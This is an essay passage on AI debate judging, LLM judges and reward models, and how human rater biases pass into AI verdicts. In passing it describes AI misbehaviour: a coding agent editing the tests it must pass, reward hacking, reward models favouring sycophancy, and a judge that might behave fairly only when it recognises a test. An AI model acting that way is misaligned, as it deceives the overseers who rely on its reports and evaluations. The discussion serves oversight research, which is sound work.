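Even a carefully considered human verdict may be wrong for a model to copy. In *How should AI debate be judged?*, Abram Demski (2020) argued that debaters learn little from a judge who simply rules for the side that seems more likely to be right. In his example, two AI systems disagree about the sum of a long list of numbers, and the judge can add only two numbers at a time. The debaters are meant to keep splitting the list and stating subtotals, as in the prime-counting example.

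Early in training, both systems make many mistakes. If system B correctly points out that system A gave a false subtotal, an honest judge still learns little about the full sum, because B's answer may be wrong too. B may therefore get no reward for the right move.

A different problem appears late in training, once system A, which answers first, has learned to give the true sum and B is left to defend a false one. An honest judge knows this and believes A. A then has no reason to split the list, since every further claim gives B something to attack. Demski wrote a parody of such a debate, in which A wins by refusing to explain anything and reminding the judge that it usually tells the truth.

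Demski's alternatives also have faults. Counting every unanswered claim as true gives an advantage to the side that speaks last. If the first side caught in a falsehood loses, the safest strategy is to say very little.

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the original debate proposal, replied that the judge should credit claims that could survive a challenge. If nobody disputes a claim and N rounds remain, the judge assumes that the debater who made it could have defended it for N rounds. If somebody disputes it, the debate moves to that claim, and under OpenAI's rules at the end of 2019, the outcome of that dispute decides the whole debate. When no rounds remain, the judge relies on what is evident and stays uncertain about the rest.

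These rules give A a reason to explain its sum. If B gives subtotals and A neither challenges them nor offers any of its own, B wins. If A offers false subtotals, B can dispute one of them and keep narrowing the debate until only two numbers are left, which the judge can add.

Christiano admitted that the assumption about unchallenged claims is false at the start of training, when debaters miss things. Even at the end of training, silence means only that neither side expects to gain much from a challenge. He called how much a judge may infer from that silence "basically the open research question", but he did not think greater precision was urgent. In practice, OpenAI told its judges to assume that both debaters' answers were reasonable, and the more helpful debater usually won. He also expected the two kinds of verdict to converge, because if debate works and the judge knows it, the side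 that wins under the rules is also the side the judge believes.

Demski found the written rules helpful but remained sceptical, partly because a dishonest debater might build a circular argument too long for any debate to expose. Vanessa Kosoy, another participant, defended honest verdicts and proposed asking yes-or-no questions and assigning each debater a side, so that the judge has no reason to trust whoever answers first. Demski agreed that this greatly reduced the problem, though it gives up the open-ended answers that the 2018 proposal allowed.

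How developers resolve this dispute determines a reward model's training labels. Suppose B exposes a false subtotal, but the judge still suspects that A's sum is closer to the truth. An honest judge names A as the winner, while a judge following Christiano's rules names B. Two predictors trained on the same transcripts could each match their human judges perfectly and still reward opposite behaviour. A high match rate therefore means little unless developers report what instructions the judges followed.

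The instructions themselves need testing on people. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes OpenAI's search for rules that would let non-experts get correct answers from experts. Barnes explained on AXRP that people who knew physics debated, people hired online who knew little physics judged, and the team changed the rules whenever a dishonest strategy worked. Theorists also treat the judge's rules as part of the design. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a debate protocol as a set of constraints on the debaters and instructions for how the human judge should evaluate their arguments.

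In 2023, Anthropic's debate team relied more on practice. It trained judges extensively on questions with known answers, let them consider the entire debate, and expected judges and debaters to learn together which norms led to accurate verdicts. A model trained to predict human judgments would do better to copy such a judge than an untrained one, if skill on questions with known answers carries over to questions without them.

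### Likeness to people

A predictor's verdict has authority because it is the verdict people would have given, so if people's judgments are biased, the predictor's will be too. Suppose that 50 of 100 used cars deserve the rating "high", but high asking prices lead people to give it to 60. A judge that rated every car correctly would disagree with people at least ten times, and a test that measures how often a judge matches people would count each disagreement as an error. A predictor with the best possible score on that test would repeat all of people's mistakes.

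In Liu and colleagues' study of debates about detective stories, slanted rhetoric shifted the verdicts of 369 human judges by an average of 8.6 percentage points. A model that predicted those judges perfectly would shift by the same amount. It would also be easier to exploit, because a debater could test it millions of times during training. Unlike the careful human judge Bowman hoped for, a fixed model cannot learn from its mistakes until someone retrains it.

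An AI judge that imitates people can be more accurate than they are. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges given human personas were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. The reason to trust such a judge is its accuracy, which people can measure only where they have another way to find the right answer.

A faithful model of human judgment is useful even if it never gives a final verdict. The project *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate* aims to model how people decide, including how presentation sways them, by giving the same advantage first to one side of a debate and then to the other and checking whether the winner changes. Developers could let debaters try to fool such a model to learn which tricks are likely to work on people, then warn human judges about those tricks or change the debate rules.

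## The case for a general AI judge under rules set by people

Google DeepMind's Amplified Oversight team wants the training signal to be as accurate as possible, whether or not people would have given the same verdicts. In an August 2026 post, Kenton and colleagues expect developers to use current AI systems to provide the reward for training the next generation. People would design the procedure (debate, in the team's own work), audit its results and revise it, rather than evaluate outputs themselves.

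### Why people would stop giving verdicts

A million-token attempt at a task is roughly 750,000 words long, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read it once. Reinforcement learning requires prompt verdicts on many such attempts. Kenton and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models use more computation on each task.

This argument rules out people but not reward models, which the post mentions as an alternative to LLM judges. The case for a general judge depends more on its flexibility. A developer can move it to a new kind of task by writing new instructions, whereas a reward model may need new human verdicts. Kenton and colleagues also think an AI judge can assess a broader range of behaviour and weigh conflicting objectives.

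Accuracy matters to the team because rewarding one mistake may affect how an agent behaves in other situations. If a coding agent earns a high reward after editing the tests it should pass, it may learn more generally to act as if the ends justify the means. A judge that catches the edited tests prevents this.

Some developers already use such judges. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes the graders in OpenAI's training. These are LLMs that read transcripts and produce scores that inform the reward.

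The work people do can be mundane. In early runs of the DeepMind maths experiment, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer ones. The researchers then limited the critic to between 50 and 150 words.

Length is a problem for audits too, since reading 100 attempts of a million tokens each would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) looks for ways to use scarce expert time better. Experts comment in ordinary language on a small number of outputs, while most of the training uses a proxy reward, which stands in for their judgment. The method assumes that experts can still judge those few outputs well.

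### Written principles in place of labels

Anthropic tried a similar division of labour in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which replaced human labels for harmlessness with labels from a language model that followed written principles. One reason was that paid human raters had rewarded an earlier assistant for dodging sensitive questions, and the assistant had learned to be evasive.

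Training had two stages. In the first, a model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer in light of a principle and rewrote it. The researchers then trained a model on the rewritten answers. In the second, a language model read a conversation, two possible replies (A and B) and one of 16 principles drawn at random. Under one principle, the model had to judge which reply was less harmful and choose the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say.

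The researchers took the probabilities that the model gave to A and B and rescaled them to add up to 100%. For example, if it gave A 42% and B 18%, with the rest going to other continuations, the label would be 70% for A. They produced 182,831 comparisons this way, added 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and trained a reward model on the mixture. People still judged helpfulness, but for harmlessness they supplied only the principles and a few worked examples.

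People can read a set of principles, but nobody can survey tens of thousands of preference labels and explain their combined effect. Principles are also quick to change. When Bai and colleagues trained a model for too long, it became harsh or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve, though the team did not measure this.

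Written principles now play a larger part in Anthropic's training. In January 2026, the company published a new constitution for its model Claude (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic says Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses, which can help train later versions. People keep revising the text, and Anthropic sought comments on it from outside experts and from earlier Claude models.

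Anthropic's previous constitution was a list of separate principles. The new one mostly explains the reasons behind its guidance, because the company thinks rigid rules can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. It still keeps a few absolute prohibitions. Relying on explanations may make Claude a more adaptable judge, but each verdict then depends more on how the model interprets the text and less on wording that people can check.

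People can have a lot of influence over a model's general behavior by choosing a few traits to train. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI picked fifteen traits, including truthfulness and openness to correction, and had a language model write conversations that test them in twelve fields. Each conversation comes with criteria for a good reply, such as clearly retracting a medical claim that nobody can verify. When these conversations made up 5% of the training data, the model did better than a comparable one on 44 of 53 separate evaluations.

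OpenAI also audits models against written rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave.

People lose some of this control when models write the rules too. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests model-written rubrics on questions that the supplied evidence cannot answer. In one medical example, the evidence included no trials on preventing infection, so an honest reply had to say the answer was unknown. The rubric gave more credit to a reply that inferred an answer anyway. A judge that followed this rubric perfectly would have rewarded the wrong reply, so people need to audit the rules as well as the verdicts.

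### When the model is right and the answer key is wrong

A second argument for the general judge is accuracy. Where someone can check the truth, human verdicts should not be the standard, because the model may be right when people are wrong.

One example, from October 2026, is *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), which collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from specialists, along with their solutions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working without human hints, at first seemed to have got several wrong. When the specialists looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer was correct in all these cases. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

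Suppose four of the original solutions were wrong. Astra would have scored 45 out of 50 against the uncorrected answer key, or 90% instead of 98%. If that key had been used in training, four correct answers would have gone unrewarded.

People were still essential here, because although Astra's answers prompted the check, the specialists had to confirm that their own solutions were wrong. This fits the DeepMind team's proposal to use people as auditors fairly well. However, the rechecking started from Astra's apparent mistakes, so it could have missed an error that Astra and a specialist shared.

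Chandra and colleagues also decided against using an LLM judge. An LLM could have compared the many equivalent forms a formula can take, but the team thought this would introduce new errors, so they asked for numerical answers instead.

Forecasts can be checked against what happens. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots on the platform Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than 90% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar change on another benchmark, which compares AI with people who have exceptional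 forecasting records.

Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, so Wilson's results don't justify treating a bot's forecast as the truth, but they don't justify treating the professionals' forecasts as the truth either. Suppose the professionals give an event a 60% chance, a bot gives it 80%, and the event happens. If forecasts are scored by their squared distance from the outcome, where lower is better, the bot gets 0.04 and the professionals get 0.16. A test of how closely the bot matched the professionals would penalise it for making the better forecast.

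These two cases support a general judge only indirectly, because they tested how well models produce answers, which is a different task from judging someone else's. Also, when a program or an event can settle a question soon enough, developers can train on the result without a judge.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes using both an LLM judge and program checks to train a model to predict what an AI agent will observe after it acts. The judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and the reward is five times the average score, up to 25. For part of the data, a program checks the prediction and gives either 25 or 0, which helps limit reward hacking. The judge is most needed for the rest of the data, but its record on checkable questions is useful evidence of how well it judges the others only if the two sets of questions are similar enough.

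### Human judgment that nobody chose

A general judge also depends on people because it is trained on human text and ratings. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the company uses crowd workers for tasks including "preference selection". *Teaching Claude Why* reports that the vast majority of Claude 4's alignment training used ordinary chat data of the kind used for learning from human feedback.

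Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* that OpenAI's reward models learn from millions of human preferences and can pick up unintended biases and quirks of the labelling. If a developer trains a model with such a reward model and later uses the trained model to judge research proposals, some of the raters' biases may still affect its verdicts, although nobody chose those raters to judge research.

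Developers who train a model on human judgments of a particular task at least know whose judgment they are copying. They can choose, instruct and replace the raters. If they use a general judge instead, they choose a finished model and may pay little attention to that choice. *Judging the Judges* (2026) notes that earlier work on rubric-based training consistently treated the judge as a fixed implementation detail, usually a single model.

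Rules help mainly with biases that their authors know about. Someone who has heard of anchoring can tell the judge to ignore a used car's asking price, though the price may still affect its judgment. But the principle about a wise and friendly person leaves the judge to work out what such a person would say, based on what it learned about wisdom in training.

The early evidence that models could judge well also relied on a particular group's views. Bai and colleagues tested models on 438 comparisons that Anthropic researchers had written and ranked, so a high score meant agreeing with those researchers. Bai and colleagues also chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way and thought a larger group should rewrite them. They warned that AI supervision could further automate decisions and quite possibly make them harder to see.

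Sodhi and colleagues use reinforcement learning to turn a reward model into a rubric that people can read, which could help an auditor notice a criterion that favours flattery. A preference for cars with high asking prices would be harder to spot, because it may appear only when someone shows the judge the same car at two prices.

### From calculations to questions of value

Skill at one kind of question may not carry over even to a closely related kind. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on ordinary questions. About a year earlier, researchers found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The experts interviewed for the post expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still worse than the top forecasters on conditional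 questions. Both kinds of question are about facts, and questions of value are even less similar to ordinary forecasting questions.

There is a similar gap in physics, where Chandra and colleagues found that agents able to do difficult calculations did not seem to share physicists' taste in problems. When asked to suggest new problems, the agents concentrated on details that people might find uninteresting. The team could not quantify this and acknowledged that other researchers might have had different experiences. Physicists are also far from unanimous about which problems are interesting.

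When Astra and a specialist disagreed about a number, the specialist could redo the calculation and find the error, but the specialist would have no such check if they disagreed about whether a problem was worth a year's work. The specialist might then adopt Astra's view because Astra had better taste, or only because it argued well.

A defender of the general judge could reply that people still set the standard on questions of value, because they write the rules. This is true only of questions the rules settle. A rule that favours important research, for example, doesn't specify how much risk of failure to accept. The judge has to decide that, and people can correct the decision only if they notice it.

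Kenton and colleagues include value judgments and trade-offs among the tasks that most need methods like debate, but so far they have tested their method only on competition maths. For fuzzy tasks, they suggest training with smaller models and using a more powerful LLM judge in place of the answer key. The stronger judge could expose mistakes that it does not share. But if both judges had learned from human writing to rate a research proposal more highly when it has a large sum attached, they would agree, and the researchers would count their shared bias as accuracy.

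## How bias in human judgments passes into a model

Irving and colleagues noted that training on human answers can remove only unsystematic errors, so a bias towards the asking price remains. The used-car example lets us calculate how much of that bias a model would inherit.

### Five raters instead of one

If a car is worth less than the fixed amount, the correct rating is "low". Suppose people wrongly rate such a car "high" 20% of the time when they see the low asking price, and 60% of the time when they see the high one. A developer who doesn't trust a single person's rating has five people rate each car independently and keeps the majority rating.

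The majority is wrong when at least three of the five are wrong. If each person errs with probability p, this happens with probability 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵, which is about 5.8% when p is 20% and about 68.3% when p is 60%. With 25 raters, the figures are about 0.04% and 85%. As with the three debate judges earlier, voting lowers the error rate where most people are right and raises it where most are wrong. If the developer averaged the votes instead, the 60% error rate would not grow, but the share of wrong votes would settle at 60%, and adding raters would only make the developer more confident in that result.

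*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies this to the comparisons that train reward models. The effects of tiredness or mood can average out when they push raters in different directions. But if shared working conditions push most raters the same way, the bias remains in the average, even if the raters never influence each other. Correlated errors also make the average less precise. If any two raters' errors correlate at 0.5, the average of five raters is only as precise as the average of about 1.7 independent ones.

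### The coefficient for the price

A simple model can learn these verdicts from a single feature, the price, which is 1 if high and 0 if low. A 20% chance of "high" means odds of 0.25, and a 60% chance means odds of 1.5. The high price therefore multiplies the odds by six. A logistic model, which uses the same curve as the pairwise formula for reward models, works with the natural logarithm of the odds:

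log-odds of "high" = −1.39 + 1.79 × price

The coefficient 1.79 is the logarithm of six. The model reproduces both human error rates exactly, and more labels of the same sort would only make the estimate of the coefficient more precise. A fuller model would also have coefficients for mileage and age, but the fitting procedure would not distinguish a good reason, such as mileage, from a bad one, such as the price.

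Cleaning the labels by majority vote among five raters per car makes this worse. The majority's error rates of 5.8% and 68.3% correspond to odds of about 0.06 and 2.15, a ratio of roughly 35, so the coefficient rises to about 3.55. Measured in log-odds, the model learns twice the bias it would have learned from the uncleaned labels.

### Hiding the price

A developer who knows about the problem can withhold the price from the model. The table shows how often the model would then rate a low-value car "high" if each price appeared on half of the cars and the raters always saw the price.

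| What the developer does | Low asking price | High asking price |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the model the price throughout | 20% | 60% |
| Hides it throughout | 40% | 40% |
| Hides it, but leaves a telltale phrase in the listing | 27% | 53% |
| Trains with it, then enters "low" for every car | 20% | 20% |
| Trains with it, then enters a halfway value for every car | 38% | 38% |

Hiding the price from the model stops it from affecting the verdict, but the labels still contain the raters' mistakes. The model learns the raters' average error and overrates all low-value cars alike. A test that swapped the prices would not reveal this error.

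The third row adds a proxy, a feature that correlates with price. Suppose the words "premium example" appear in 90% of high-priced listings and 10% of low-priced ones. The model learns to output "high" for 56% of listings with the phrase and 24% of those without it. Averaged over all listings, 26 points of the original 40-point gap between high-priced and low-priced listings remain. A tester who changed the price but not the phrase would miss this remaining gap.

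Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, derive a general rule for how much bias a model inherits from its labels. When the labels favour one group by a fixed average amount, the inherited bias is that amount multiplied by how much the model's estimate of a person's group changes when the signs of group membership are swapped. They tested the rule on 1,112 applications to a master's programme, each scored from 4 to 20. They added points to men's scores, took points from women's, and trained a model on numerical summaries of the application documents, leaving out the gender field.

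The summaries revealed applicants' gender almost perfectly. Swapping names, pronouns and similar signs changed the estimated probability that an applicant was male by 91 percentage points. If men gain one point on average and women lose one, the labels contain a two-point gap, and about 1.8 points of it pass into the model. When the bias was largest, at 2.5 points each way, almost no women remained in the top fifth.

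In the same experiment, a model trained on the original scores favoured female-presenting versions of an application by 0.67 points, a bias that nobody had put into the labels. Isley and colleagues suspect that the summaries left out something relevant to admission that is more common among women, and that the model used gender as a stand-in for it. When they gave a model richer information about the applicants, the bias almost vanished, so a biased model does not prove that its raters were biased.

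Entering the same price for every car, as in the last two rows, has an advantage over hiding the price during training. If the raters reacted only to the price, a model that is trained with the price visible does not learn to use the phrase "premium example" as a substitute for it. The bias is then contained in one coefficient, which the developer can switch off. But someone has to choose the price to enter. Entering "low" gives the fewest errors on these cars, but it may make the judge undervalue good ones. A large language model also has no separate input for the price, and it may treat an odd-looking price as information.

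All this is easiest when the cue is unrelated to quality, like a coin toss. Length is harder because a longer answer is sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and others on two methods that weakened the link between length and reward. Both methods made the reward model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

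### Other ways in

A model learns from a vast amount of text before anyone trains it to judge. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. The scores of ten leading reward models differed according to the language model they were built on. Those built on Google's Gemma ranked words about relationships higher, while those built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher. When a single developer trained one of each on the same human choices, the Gemma-based model ranked "Love" first and the Llama-based model ranked "Freedom" first.

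Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical data with identical settings. On one dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training but never closed. It took about 100,000 comparisons for the Gemma and Llama models to converge, and even then both still differed from a third family, Qwen. Nobody can say whether love or freedom is the right answer, so the gap is more a difference in values than an error. The study traced the gap to the underlying models but did not identify the texts responsible. Still, it shows that a reward model can lean in a direction that none of its raters chose.

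The choice of raters also affects the judgments. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research showing that raters' beliefs and identities affect which messages they label toxic, and suggest that distressing work may shift a rater's verdicts over time. They propose a way to test this but have no results yet. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that people who rate answers to their own questions will reward agreement more than outside raters would, because the askers hold the misconception in the question.

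Written instructions can fail to keep a bias out of a model's judgments. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had language models rank responses by how well they fitted Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy, or agreeing with users whether or not they are right. They then worked out which of 89 scored criteria best explained the rankings. Sycophancy had a positive weight for Gemma 3 12B, so the model had rewarded sycophantic responses despite the constitution. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. Instructions could also introduce a bias. For example, a judge instructed to consider everything in the listing would have to count the asking price.

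Finally, the prompt may contain a cue that biases the judge. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, list twelve types of cue. Some are in the answer, such as a confident tone, and others are in the text around it, such as a remark that 90% of people prefer the second answer. They do not count every mistake as bias. A judge that misses a false statement because it lacks the knowledge has made an error of ability, which removing cues will not fix. Deleting a cue from the prompt also leaves the judge sensitive to it, so the bias will reappear when the cue does.

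### Tracing a reward model's lean to its labels

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 of the comparisons used to train four reward models. When only one of the two answers used list-style formatting, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The team then rewrote answers to add a single feature without changing the content, and asked both people and models to choose between the versions. Across five features, the correlation between having more of the feature and being chosen was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

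A correlation does not show that the labels caused the bias. The team then got better evidence by adding training pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature lost. The average difference between how often models and people preferred the altered answers fell from 20.5 to 10 percentage points, and the models' scores on a general benchmark hardly changed. So labels can reduce a reward model's bias.

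Gaebler and colleagues showed that labels can introduce bias into a model. The task was to recommend one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other by men. Only the person's name and pronouns varied. At the start, 52–58% of the preferences matched gender stereotypes. The team flipped a growing share of the rest to match too, up to all of them, and trained five reward models on each version of the data. Every reward model then picked answers for 1,000 new cases, each written once with a woman's name and once with a man's, and the team trained a language model on those picks.

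The more labels the team had flipped, the more often the final language model recommended the stereotypical job. The bias also spread to film recommendations, although the team had not altered any labels about films. So a bias that a judge learns from verdicts about cars may also appear in its verdicts about research proposals.

In the same experiment, reward models that scored answers only on written criteria barely changed. One criterion measured whether the answer treated men and women differently, but none recorded which of them benefited, so the reward model could hardly express a stereotype. The comparison was not quite even, because the criteria-based models learned from half as many of the altered pairs, mixed with unaltered rankings from other tasks, which probably weakened the bias somewhat. For cars, the equivalent would be to score age, mileage and condition separately and leave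 out the price. But if an LLM reads the full listing to score the condition, the price could still affect that score.

Shapira and colleagues use theory to connect raters' labels to rewards for agreeing with the user. They compare answers that endorse a user's false belief with answers that correct it, and average the log-odds that raters prefer the endorsement. If the pairwise formula fits the raters' choices, the sign of this average determines which group of answers gets the higher mean reward. Counting how many comparisons each group wins can give the wrong sign. Suppose ten agreeing answers are each compared with the same correction. Raters prefer nine of them to the correction 55% of the time, and the tenth, which is outrageous, only 5% of the time. The log-odds are +0.20 for each of the nine and −2.94 for the tenth, for an average of −0.11. The correction therefore gets a higher reward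 than the agreeing answers do on average, even though it loses nine of the ten comparisons.

To measure how often the reward favours agreement over correction in practice, they collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with public reward models. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then sampled several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, the chosen answers agreed more often on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the rest.

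A reward model might side with a mistaken user because it cannot identify the correct answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) rules this out by keeping only questions on which the reward model scored the correct option highest when the user suggested nothing. A user's suggestion still swayed all five reward models tested, though it swayed the four newer ones much less than the oldest. These experiments on agreement did not alter any labels, so they are weaker evidence about the cause than the results from flipping job preferences.

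### No bias, less, the same, more, or the opposite

In the example, people's error rate on low-value cars differs by 40 percentage points between the two prices. A judge trained on their verdicts could show no difference, a smaller one, the same one, a larger one, or a difference in the opposite direction.

Which of these happens can depend on how the judge turns its probabilities into verdicts. For a low-value car, the logistic model that uses the price gives "high" a probability of 20% when the price is low and 60% when it is high. If it draws its verdicts at random with those probabilities, it has the same bias as people. If it always gives the more likely verdict, it rates every low-value car correctly when the price is low and wrongly when the price is high, so the gap grows from 40 to 100 points. A model that doesn't use the price gives "high" a 40% chance, so under the same rule it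 would always answer "low" and make no mistakes on these cars. But if the raters had seen the high price on more than three-quarters of the cars, it would always answer "high" and be wrong on all of them.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports amplification of this kind. Fifty people saw groups of twelve faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their 5,000 answers classified 65% of new groups as sad.

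To find out why, they changed how noisy the labels were. A network trained on labels that were accurate except for a 3-point bias towards "sad" learned the same 3-point bias, but one trained on random labels with that bias answered "sad" every time. The random labels contained no other pattern to learn, so always answering "sad" was the best way to predict them. Training can therefore turn a slight bias in noisy labels into a consistent one. This risk is particularly high for the most subjective tasks, where raters disagree most.

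The amplified bias can also return to people. In the same study, new participants who saw the network's answers went from calling 50% of the groups sad to 56%, even though they gave their own answer to each one first. If a developer collects new labels from people who use a biased judge, those labels may have shifted towards the judge's answers.

Whether a bias counts as amplified also depends on what the model is compared with. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred list formatting far more often than the 65.5% rate in the training labels. But people shown the same rewritten pairs preferred it about as often as the models did, perhaps because the formatting stood out more when nothing else differed. The reward models favored agreement with the user less than people did, and favored jargon and vagueness much more.

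Attempts to remove a bias can overshoot. After the extra training, the same reward models disagreed with people slightly more often about formatting and agreement, two features they had not overvalued before. A judge trained hard enough against favoring cars with high asking prices might develop the reverse bias and mark those cars down.

### Where the bias sits in the network

Anyone can read the logistic model's price coefficient and set it to zero, but a large language model has billions of weights, and none is labeled "price". In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for an equivalent of that coefficient in three open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. They took answers to test questions and added cues that didn't change the content, such as a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. Notes like this lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by an average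 of 1.56 points on a scale from 1 to 10.

Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, as the model processes text. Xu and colleagues recorded this state with and without a cue, in cases where the cue had clearly changed the score, and calculated the typical difference. Each type of cue shifted the state in its own direction, and these directions were more clearly separated in the later layers. When they added a cue's direction to the hidden state for an answer without the cue, the judge scored the answer as if the cue were there. When they subtracted it for an answer with the cue, the score returned almost to normal. A random shift of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect, and the direction for a different cue had about half.

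This is good evidence that the direction can control the score, though Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may normally use other pathways too. The directions are also useful for predicting which verdicts a cue will spoil. The researchers tested a simple formula based on them on three sets of questions they had not used to fit it. Given one spoiled verdict and one fair one, the formula ranked them correctly 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model that saw only the text.

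Some cues had the opposite of their expected effect. For example, a note that 92% of reviewers had found an answer helpful lowered Llama's scores on all nine sets of questions. If people tend to go along with a favourable majority, this is the reverse of the human bias, but the study did not test people. It also examined only finished judges, so its results don't show whether a direction came from pretraining or from human ratings. Researchers could find out by looking for the same direction in a model before and after it is trained on human ratings.

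## A test of whether an AI judge reproduces biased human valuations

Xu and colleagues could examine the internals of their judges because the weights were public. A developer who rents a judge from another company usually sees only its verdicts, but can still run a simpler test. Psychologists know of questions on which people's valuations are biased, such as whether something has a high or low value when an arbitrary sum is attached to it. The proposed test is to ask an AI judge such questions and see whether it gives the same biased answers.

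A rough version of this test takes an afternoon. Finding out whether the judge got its bias from people takes much longer, because a person and a model can have the same bias for different reasons.

### Related proposals

Irving and colleagues suggested a similar test in 2018. They had built a game in which two people debate whether a hidden photo shows a cat or a dog, but they expected readers to doubt that success at this would carry over to moral questions, where the judge may start with a mistaken view. They proposed picking a subject on which people answering alone are prone to bias, then measuring how the bias changes when the judge hears a debate of two or three steps. Unlike the value test, which puts the same question to different judges, their experiment would have kept the human judge and varied the debate.

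*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* lists known biases as an optional feature of a good debate task and gives two examples. One is a résumé experiment that Irving also described on a podcast. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job ads with about 5,000 résumés under randomly chosen names. Irving and Askell noted that repeating the experiment with debates could not match the original exactly, because the employers had not known they were in an experiment.

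The other example uses gambles, such as a choice between $2 for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of $1 and a 60% chance of $3. The gamble is worth $2.20 on average, but someone who prefers the certain $2 has not necessarily made a mistake. Erev and others described such gambles with eleven numbers, which are enough to reproduce 14 known biases, so a program can generate as many new gambles as are needed for a test.

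Esther Liu's project *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, which aimed for a first version by September 2026, swaps an advantage between the two sides of a debate and can measure its effect. If side A wins 60% of debates when it has the advantage and 45% when its opponent has it, the effect is 15 percentage points, whichever side is right. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) ask whether LLMs repeat the biases people show when they rate employees, which is close to the question in the value test.

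### Finding errors without an answer key

Nobody can look up the value of a research proposal. Irving and Askell faced the same difficulty with résumés, since nobody knows whether an applicant deserves the job. But most people agree that the answer should not depend on the applicant's name, which is enough to detect bias. Similarly, a coin flip doesn't change a proposal's value. If the flip decides whether judges see a large or a small sum, and they rate the proposal "high" more often when they see the large one, some of their verdicts must be wrong.

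Researchers can calculate a minimum error rate. Suppose judges rate a set of proposals "high" 65% of the time with the large sum and 45% of the time with the small one. If a proposal deserves "low", every "high" is an error, so the error rates under the two sums add up to at least the gap between the two "high" percentages. The same holds if the proposal deserves "high", because every "low" is then an error. With equal numbers of verdicts under each sum, at least 10% of all verdicts, half the 20-point gap, must be wrong, although nobody can say which ones. This calculation assumes that each proposal has a right answer, and it leaves out errors that occur equally under both sums.

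Zhou and colleagues' measure does need an answer key. It is the share of initially correct verdicts that became wrong after they added a cue. This mixes bias with noise. A judge that ignores the cue but has a random 20% chance of error on each attempt would still get 20% of those questions wrong the second time. The measure also ignores wrong verdicts that the cue corrected.

An AI judge may draw information from a cue that researchers consider irrelevant. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) asked GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, to act as a shopper looking at one of 40 supermarket products. They varied the price from zero to twice its usual level. When they asked the model to fill in other details, a higher price led it to report higher prices for the last purchase and for a competing product, and a later expiry date. About 1,000 people bought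 less as prices rose, but the model's willingness to buy first rose and then fell.

A judge that takes a high asking price as a sign of a well-kept car is making a reasonable inference from incomplete information, not anchoring. Research proposals are even trickier because a reviewer may mistake the attached sum for the budget. Gui and Toubia tried specifying more of the background, but the model then gave details such as a competitor's price more weight than an ordinary shopper would. Telling the model how the experiment was designed worked better, improving the simulation for every model they tested.

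A car listing could therefore state that a coin toss determined the asking price, as long as the human judges read the same statement. The listing should not mention anchoring, because an AI judge that recognises the test may correct for the bias only during the test.

### Setting up the comparison

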